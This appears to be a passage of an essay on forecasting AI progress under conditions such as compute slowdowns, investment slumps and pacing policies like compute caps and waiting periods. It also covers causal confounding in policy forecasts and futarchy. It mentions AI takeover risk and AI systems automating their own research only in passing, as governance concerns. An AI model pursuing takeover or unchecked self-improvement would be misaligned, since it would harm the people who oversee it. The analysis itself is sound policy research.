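Some of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI began with the compute it would need. In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much training compute an AI system would need to match people, using comparisons with biology called biological anchors. One anchor started from the computing power of the human brain, and another started from all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the estimates and forecast when developers would have that much effective compute, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. The median date was in the 2050s.

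Davidson's 2023 model, which originally predicted 2040, is known as the compute-centric model. It built on Cotra's approach and reached an earlier date by including the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research.

Neither forecast date has arrived, but people can already check the forecasts' inputs. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, about a third of the actual rate. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close. The error came mainly from algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

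A simplified calculation shows how useful a compute condition would have been in 2020. The compute range in the essay spans about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, crossing that range takes 12 / log₁₀ g years. The essay's other numbers imply the 2.8-fold growth forecast for compute alone in this table.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Years to close the gap |
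|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 22 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (forecast) | 18 |
| 2.8-fold (forecast) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 12 |

Knowing the true growth of compute would have removed about four of the forecast's ten years of error, while knowing the true growth of algorithmic efficiency would have removed nearly all of it.

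Cotra based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 system. Cotra acknowledged in the report that algorithms had received the least time of any part of the model. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn also criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for key inputs such as algorithmic efficiency, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

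Once corrected, Davidson's model gives a date close to what many people now expect. The essay counts this in the method's favour, but it is weak evidence because those people could be wrong. The estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs is still untested, and correcting the growth rates doesn't check it.

### What a compute condition has to state

"Given a model trained with 10^26 FLOP" is therefore too vague to narrow a hazard forecast much. A more useful condition would be "given a general-purpose model trained in 2028 with 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, at that year's level of algorithmic efficiency, and run with a code interpreter, web access and up to $1,000 of compute per attempt". Forecasters should also specify whether the model learned from a stronger one.

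The date matters a lot because the forecaster can infer from it roughly which algorithms are available. But the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain, so a careful forecaster would also state an assumed rate, such as 3.5-fold a year, and show how the answer changes at 2-fold or 10-fold. The budget and tools should match the hazard. An estimate of what a lone novice could do should assume a smaller budget than one for a well-funded criminal group.

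Each detail added to the condition narrows the forecast but makes the condition less likely to hold. If a condition has four independent parts, each 60% likely, all four will hold only 13% of the time, so a planner also needs forecasts for the other 87% of cases.

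## How much later would thresholds be crossed if compute or investment slowed?

To estimate how long a shortage of compute or money would delay a hazard threshold, a forecaster needs a model of how progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* provides a simple one, in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

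### From compute to time horizon

In the model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A · C).

Researchers raise A by running experiments. The growth rate of A is

g_A = k · E^λ / A^β,

where E is experiment compute and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Researchers' time does not appear because the model assumes that compute is the bottleneck.

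Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate g_E. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate doubles the doubling time.) If A grows quickly, A^β outpaces E^λ and progress slows. If A grows slowly, E^λ pulls ahead and progress speeds up. The growth of A therefore settles where the two rise equally fast, which means β · g_A = λ · g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E.

At recent rates of compute growth, half of the adjustment takes only months.

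Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at a rate of γ(g_C + g_A). If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g.

This equation is useful for forecasting only if γ stays the same as models improve. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that γ has stayed constant, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The multiplier γ(1 + λ/β) is then also constant, and equals c in the earlier formula for the wait, T = D / (c · g). They use 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so c is about 0.9. OpenAI's history suggests that c is closer to 1, since its models' horizons and its compute grew at nearly the same rate.

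Adding human researchers to the model changes the projected slowdown only slightly. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that growth continued while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, the nearly straight line between log compute and log horizon should have the same slope for Llama 3.1 as for Qwen 2.5. To check this, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a single slope to 30 data points, giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own intercept. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts.

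The line may have flattened at the top because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. The largest model therefore had much less text for its size than the smallest. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but the direct measurements of Llama's horizons were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test also doesn't show whether experiment compute drives better algorithms, which matters just as much for the effect of a slowdown.

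Fithian found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve, which is another reason to doubt that γ is constant. Horizons are easier to lengthen between 2 and 30 minutes. The best AI systems passed through this range between 2019 and 2025, so some of the growth in their horizons may have needed unusually little improvement. If so, longer horizons will need more compute than the model predicts.

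### The delay under OpenAI's projection

Suppose compute growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, s years from now. A milestone that was T years away, with T greater than s, then arrives after s + (T − s)/f years, so the delay is

(T − s) · (1/f − 1).

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. If growth halves in two years' time, for example, a milestone three years away is delayed by one year and a milestone six years away by four.

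Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, reported by The Information. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of the 2029 implied by the trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach the same horizon later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the progress takes place during the slow period.

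The delays could be even longer. When the researchers let γ fall as compute rose, the curve fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. This increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Both versions use the same compute projection and fit the data well, so the five-year difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the model.

### Did the link hold in 2026?

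The paper used a doubling time of seven months, but Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 3.6 months. Extending the seven-month trend from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about 12 hours for November 2026, less than half the 27 hours that METR measured.

Some of the gap could come from the measurements, because METR has changed its tasks. METR (2026) warned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler could not check whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

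If the acceleration is real and the link to compute held, the exponential growth rate of compute must have nearly doubled too. With c close to 1, a developer's R&D compute (what it uses for research and training) would have gone from growing about 3.3-fold a year to growing about tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grew only about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though FLOP would have grown somewhat faster because computation got cheaper.

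More money has become available since then. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Its R&D compute may not have grown as fast, because much of the revenue pays for serving customers.

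### How much AI speeds up AI research

The other explanation is that AI systems now do enough research to speed up progress. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

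METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

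METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

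In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (on a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

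- Models also improve because training compute grows. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic part, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Algorithmic research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4-fold to 9-fold.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

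Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's last figure. But METR (2026) guessed in a July note that speeding up researchers about 3.5-fold would be enough to double overall progress. The answers differ mainly because nobody knows how well labour can make up for a lack of experiments.

### Compute as a rival explanation

Even if AI is speeding up researchers, they may also be getting more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

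labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires a 5.3-fold increase in labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only a 2.5-fold increase if R&D compute rises by the same factor as labour. Allowing for a rise in R&D compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, because R&D compute also includes experiments. A company could run far more experiments while its largest training runs grew at the usual rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish how they allocate compute, which would help settle the question.

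Reinforcement learning may also explain the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have reached the same stage later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration.

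Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they began using more compute to run models, so the data don't show how much each contributed.

Developers can increase reinforcement learning quickly while it uses little of their compute, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January revision, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time still implies roughly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

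### What AI labour does to the link

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker deliberately excluded a software intelligence explosion (their "software-only singularity"), but AI can speed up research without causing one. A small extension of their equations shows how this would affect the link with compute.

Let research effort be E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is labour and α is its weight. Suppose that AI does all the labour, and that the amount it does rises in proportion to both compute and algorithmic efficiency, because more efficient models do more research on the same chips. Labour then grows at the rate g + g_A. Algorithmic progress settles where

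g_A = (λ/β) · (g + α · g_A),

which gives

g_A = (λ/β) · g / (1 − α · λ/β).

If α is 0.67, the value Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use for OpenAI, efficiency grows 2.6 times as fast as compute instead of 0.95 times. The horizon then grows about 1.85 times as fast as in the original model for the same compute growth. METR's doubling times imply a similar acceleration, 1.94-fold, but the match is probably partly luck because people still do some of the research.

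In this version, horizon growth is still proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth. This is because the AIs doing research run on chips, so fewer chips means fewer of them. The proportionality fails only if α · λ/β reaches 1, at which point progress accelerates even with fixed compute. The estimates here give a value of 0.64.

A forecaster can therefore be right about compute and still badly wrong about dates. Someone who had known every developer's compute in advance but used the pre-2025 value of c could have expected horizons to grow about half as fast as they did.

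### A sudden tenfold cut

A slump or a government could also reduce the amount of compute, not just slow its growth. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, an AI company that suddenly lost 90% of its R&D compute and stayed at that level would progress about 6 times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8) than if it had kept all its compute but bought no more.

The answer depends on what the cut applies to. Many models of AI progress calculate effective compute as A · C, where C is all the training compute a company has used so far. There are two ways to put a tenfold cut into such a model, and both give misleading results:

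- **Cutting C tenfold.** Effective compute falls tenfold overnight, as if the company had lost its best model and had to retrain on a smaller budget. This overstates the slowdown, because the company still has the model and can use it for research.
- **Keeping C but adding to it at a tenth of the speed.** Algorithms keep improving and the model applies each improvement to all of C, including computation from years ago. Progress slows by only about half or less. This understates the slowdown, because a company has to spend new compute to benefit from a new algorithm.

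The modified model avoids both problems by applying today's algorithms only to today's training. Let Q be the effective compute accumulated in the best model and u the training compute used per year. Then Q grows by A · u a year, and the rate of progress is

p = A · u / Q.

A tenfold cut in u makes p fall tenfold at once. It then recovers, because A keeps improving while Q grows slowly. If n is the growth rate of A · u, the rate of progress changes according to

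dp/dt = p · (n − p),

so p rises until it equals n. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing tenfold a year, p would be back to half its old level after about 11 months. The actual recovery would be slower and incomplete, because the company would also have less compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

To find the lasting slowdown N, compare a company that kept its compute with one that lost nine tenths of it, at the moment each reaches the same Q. Once the rate of progress has settled, it equals the growth rate of A, which is research effort divided by A^β. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of r, then

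N = r · (A_cut / A_full)^β.

The company with less compute needs better algorithms to reach the same Q. Since A = p · Q / u, and u is ten times smaller and p is N times smaller after the cut,

A_cut / A_full = 10 / N.

Substituting this into the first equation gives N^(1+β) = r · 10^β, or

N = (r · 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find and the slowdown is r. If β is very large, better algorithms are almost impossible to find, so the company can't make up for its lost compute and the slowdown approaches the full tenfold. The table uses illustrative values between these extremes.

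| Fall in research effort (r) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 4-fold | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 6-fold | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.4 |

The values cover nearly the same range as the model's 80% interval, and simulations of the full model agree fairly well with the formula. At the central settings, the slowdown stays between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of the capability level at which the cut happens. For a cut two years before coding is fully automated, the median slowdown is about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving today. Another important input, how much research effort depends on experiment compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

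If the remaining progress towards a threshold would take one year with frozen compute, it would take about six years after the cut (range 3.5 to 8). The model probably understates the delay somewhat, because it treats training as one continuous run. A company that had to train a new AI system from scratch would take longer.

A forecaster who assumes a tenfold cut in compute also has to say what happens to compute afterward, because the delay could be two years or decades. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, algorithms can't keep improving at a steady rate unless compute keeps growing, so progress fades if compute stays frozen. If compute instead starts growing again at its old rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the eventual delay is the time needed to regain the lost compute, or log 10 / log 3.3 ≈ 1.9 years.

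### Lead times

Compute growth may slow even if investors remain enthusiastic, because larger expansions need things that take longer to build. Using 2025 figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning an expansion and deploying the model it makes possible.

| What the expansion requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
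|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

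Longer lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They prefer to fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate. At 2.2-fold growth a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

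Reaching the same amount of compute in ten years instead of five halves the average growth rate. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a capability that would have arrived in 2030 would arrive in about 2035 instead. This assumes that the compute needed stays the same, but AI's help with research could reduce it.

Lead times could turn out shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes a year or two. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that saw AI as a national priority could pay for several steps at once. Better ways to predict a model's economic value would let investors commit earlier. Epoch AI thinks the effect of lead times could plausibly be half its central estimate, but it still expects a slowdown.

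A slowdown in compute or investment may not show up in the largest training runs at first, so a forecaster who tracked only those would notice it late. Epoch AI expects that developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. Some of that compute would come from experiments, so algorithms would improve more slowly.

### An investment slump

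AI share prices fell sharply in late 2026, which makes a slump in investment a more pressing scenario. Lower share prices affect a developer's compute indirectly, by making it more expensive to issue shares or borrow, and a developer with enough revenue can keep buying chips anyway. Todd's revenue figures predate the fall, so they don't show how well revenue has held up since.

A hypothetical example shows how much revenue matters. Suppose a company pays for half of its compute from revenue and half from outside investment, and the outside investment disappears after a period in which its compute spending grew 2.2-fold a year.

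- If revenue triples over the next year, the company can spend 1.5 times its original budget instead of 2.2 times. It is about six months behind its old path, and catching up.
- If revenue grows by only half, it can spend 0.75 times its original budget. It is about 16 months behind, and falling further back.

A slump could slow revenue too, since some of the customers depend on the same investors.

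A cut in spending reduces compute only after a delay. Existing chips keep working, and companies usually finish data centres that are nearly complete. They first cancel projects they have not started, which would have opened one to three years later. Progress then slows over the following months as companies do fewer experiments and smaller training runs.

The table shows the delays from the formula if a slump began now and reduced compute growth 18 months later. The horizon starts at today's 27 hours, and the thresholds are one working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,004 hours). The first two rows assume that, without the slump, the horizon would keep doubling every 3.6 months, and the last two assume that the doubling time would return to seven months.

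| Horizon | Doubling time without a slump | Wait without a slump | Extra delay if compute growth halves | Extra delay if it falls by three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.6 months | 9 months | None | None |
| One year | 3.6 months | 22 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| One month | 7 months | 18 months | Under 1 month | 1 month |
| One year | 7 months | 44 months | 26 months | 6 years 5 months |

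An investment slump can delay a one-year horizon by anywhere from four months to more than six years, depending on how severe it is and how fast AI would have progressed without it. The one-month horizon barely moves in any row, because models reach it before or soon after the slump affects compute. A slump is therefore a poor reason to postpone safeguards against a threshold that models are close to reaching.

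Automating AI research may be one such threshold. Lifland and colleagues expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI systems able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a slump that didn't reduce compute until 2028 would come too late to delay that threshold, though it could still slow the work those systems did afterward.

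## Can a forecast conditioned on a policy show what the policy would do?

Conditioning on a policy is harder than conditioning on a chip shortage because, as with the licensing law described earlier, the policy's adoption can itself be a sign of danger. A forecast of what will happen if a government adopts the policy can therefore make a useful policy look harmful. To estimate the policy's effect, a forecaster can instead work out what would follow from imposing it on an otherwise unchanged world.

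### The forecast without a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers, which they call a "superhuman AI researcher", will arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They used several methods to estimate this date. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date |
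|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in general capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
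| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match the speed-up implied by METR's report | February 2027 |

The last method treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as evidence about which versions of the model are plausible. This is a good way to learn from an observation but not to study the effect of a policy. A forecaster who kept only the runs in which research compute grew slowly would also select for whatever tends to accompany slow growth, such as disappointing models that put investors off. To find the effect of a cap on compute, the forecaster has to take the same runs and impose the cap on each.

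The condition is a little vague. The forecast does not define how long a delay must be to count as substantial, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research would qualify. Lifland and colleagues also want the condition to fail, since they call for an industry-wide pause. If companies do pause, nobody will be able to check whether the 2027 forecast was right.

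### How a 15% cap becomes a one-year delay

People who want to slow AI development without stopping it usually call this "pacing". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a version in which AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In the paper's example, a company starts with 66% of its compute contributing to capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data.

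Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to set up a more durable policy, such as an international agreement.

An earlier proposal from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, shows how the group makes this kind of estimate:

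1. Run the AI Futures Model without the policy, using one forecaster's median value for each parameter.
2. Reduce the share of compute for capabilities research from the policy's start date. The August version reserved 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies would have to publish, which left 5%. The group assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would.
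3. Run the model again and measure how much later each milestone arrives.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer for the 15% cap. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. If the sixfold slowdown estimated earlier for a sudden tenfold cut scales down as a power law, progress would at first be about three times slower. But a cap fixes a share, and the company's total compute keeps growing. At 3.3-fold growth a year, 15% of the total will equal what 66% is today after

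log(66/15) / log 3.3 ≈ 1.2 years.

Capabilities compute therefore follows its old path about 15 months late. In a model where progress depends on compute and accumulated algorithms, progress can't be delayed by more than that, because the company starts the capped period with today's algorithms rather than those of 15 months ago. A milestone only months away would be delayed less, since the company would reach it before falling the full 15 months behind.

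The limit depends on how fast total compute grows. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the limit would be about 23 months, so the same cap would have more effect during an investment slump. A forecast conditioned on the cap must still account for uncertainty about investment, even though the cap fixes how companies divide their compute.

### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause but has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Two analyses used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of this wait: *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

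| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
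| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. For later milestones the delay is longer than the wait itself, probably because slightly slower research delays each of several generations of models. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay those capabilities by that much.

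The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A company that had to wait only after major releases could keep using the smaller improvements in between.

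### Which threshold, and which outcome

The length of a delay also depends on the capability threshold. According to AI Futures Project, most of the delay from a constant cap on research compute comes at relatively low levels of capability. Allowing only models at least nine months old to do AI research would slow progress less at first and more later, when new models speed up research most. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine the two.

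The cap looks better to someone worried about a cyber threshold that models are about to cross, but it would do less for someone worried about the last stages of automated research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly objects that a pause may not add time at the capability levels where society needs it most. It recommends adjusting limits on research compute as circumstances change and taxing the deployment of models above a certain capability.

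A policy can also reduce the risk without changing when AI systems reach any threshold. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company shifts compute from customers to safety research, new capabilities still arrive on the same dates. In the baseline model, this shift lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

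Gan's percentages depend heavily on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured well. But a planner who looked only at the date of a threshold would wrongly conclude that such a policy did nothing. In Gan's model, slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the risks of the current one for longer.

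### Doubts about the estimates

The delay from a policy is measured against development without it, which may not proceed at full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If working more steadily prevents such setbacks, pacing might slow the United States only slightly or not at all.

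The setbacks happened, but a cap or a waiting period might not have prevented them. If preventing them saved weeks or months, that could cancel the two-month delay from a 60-to-90-day wait, but it would offset only part of the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap.

Parrack also makes a different assumption about how compute affects research speed. A leading US company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. By that rule, a 4.4-fold cut in compute would reduce research speed to about half, compared with a third in the calculation above. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the calculation above also allows for smaller training runs.

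Some sceptics doubt that an intelligence explosion is close enough for a cap now to be worthwhile. In a November podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed amount of compute. Erdil thinks the evidence does not yet support this.

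Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he thinks it is too early to pause. On that timeline, a cap would have to stay in force for about 13 years to delay the 2040 milestone by 15 months. If a government lifted it much earlier, companies could return the compute to research and recover some of the lost time.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a rebound would occur only if people suddenly reversed or evaded the restriction and progress could catch up with where it would have been without it. A forecast for a temporary policy therefore also needs to specify when the policy ends.

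### When adopting a policy is evidence of danger

The estimates above come from changing one input to a model and holding the others fixed. Forecasting platforms and expert groups more often ask people what will happen if a policy passes. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop that used both forecasts and scenarios. One question concerned hardware policies and the number of developers close to the frontier in 2030. The median probability of more than ten such developers was 51% in one case and 68% in the other.

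Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative. Even with thousands of answers, the 17-point gap would not necessarily measure the policy's effect, because governments might be more likely to restrict hardware when they see many developers catching up.

A forecast conditioned on a policy can be misleading about what the policy would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI systems will soon show clear signs of danger. Suppose also that a government is much more likely to adopt a pause if those signs appear, and that the pause halves the risk of a serious incident whether or not they do.

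| | Danger evident (30%) | Danger not evident (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts a pause | 50% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Risk of an incident with a pause | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Risk of an incident without a pause | 40% | 4% | 14.8% |

A forecaster who knows all these numbers is asked for the risk if the government pauses. A pause would mean that danger was probably evident, with a probability of 0.15/0.185, or 81%. Without a pause, that probability is only 18%. The correct forecasts are

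P(incident | pause) = 0.811 × 0.20 + 0.189 × 0.02 ≈ 17%

P(incident | no pause) = 0.184 × 0.40 + 0.816 × 0.04 ≈ 11%.

The pause appears to raise the risk by half, although it actually halves it. Neither forecast contains a mistake, and a perfect record of past accuracy would not help. A planner who wants the effect of the pause needs the last column of the table, which weights both kinds of world by how common they are and not by how often they lead to a pause:

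P(incident | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4%.

Statisticians write "do" for an action that someone imposes regardless of the circumstances. The equivalent figure for imposing no pause is 14.8%.

Some current proposals would create this problem. The think tank IFP suggests that companies should move resources away from automated AI research once that research passes a danger threshold. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls such schemes conditional pacing and notes that a company might pace one week and not the next. A good scheme would apply most often in dangerous weeks, so weeks with pacing could have more incidents than weeks without it, even if pacing prevented many.

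The phrase "if pacing is adopted" is also ambiguous. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice. One respondent might picture a 14-day wait and another a 15% cap, and by the estimates above, their effects differ by a factor of about 25.

### The debate over decision markets

Conditional forecasts matter even more if governments use them to choose policies. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters choose goals and officials use betting markets to decide how to reach them. Traders bet on a measure of success, such as national welfare, under each policy. If the government does not adopt a policy, the market refunds the bets that depended on it. Officials adopt a policy when the bets imply better results with it than without it.

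Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argues that the prices in such a market show the expected outcome given that officials choose the policy, rather than the policy's effect on it. In the pause example, prices of 17% and 11% would lead officials to reject the pause.

The objection can apply even when prices alone determine the decision. Suppose officials will choose whichever of two safety rules has the higher price. Rule A has a 60% chance of preventing an incident. Rule B is equally likely to always work or never work, and a few traders may have seen a study that shows which. A bet on B counts only if officials choose B, and they are more likely to choose it if the study was favourable. A trader who has not seen the study can therefore sensibly pay more than 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if B works. If enough traders do this, B's price may rise above A's even when nobody has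 seen the study.

Hanson replies that the flaw is minor and arises when decision-makers know things that traders don't. He recommends letting insiders trade, setting the time of the decision in advance so that the final prices include the latest information, and making a small share of decisions at random. In the pause example, if signs of danger are public before the decision, traders will compare 20% with 40%, and the market will favour the pause.

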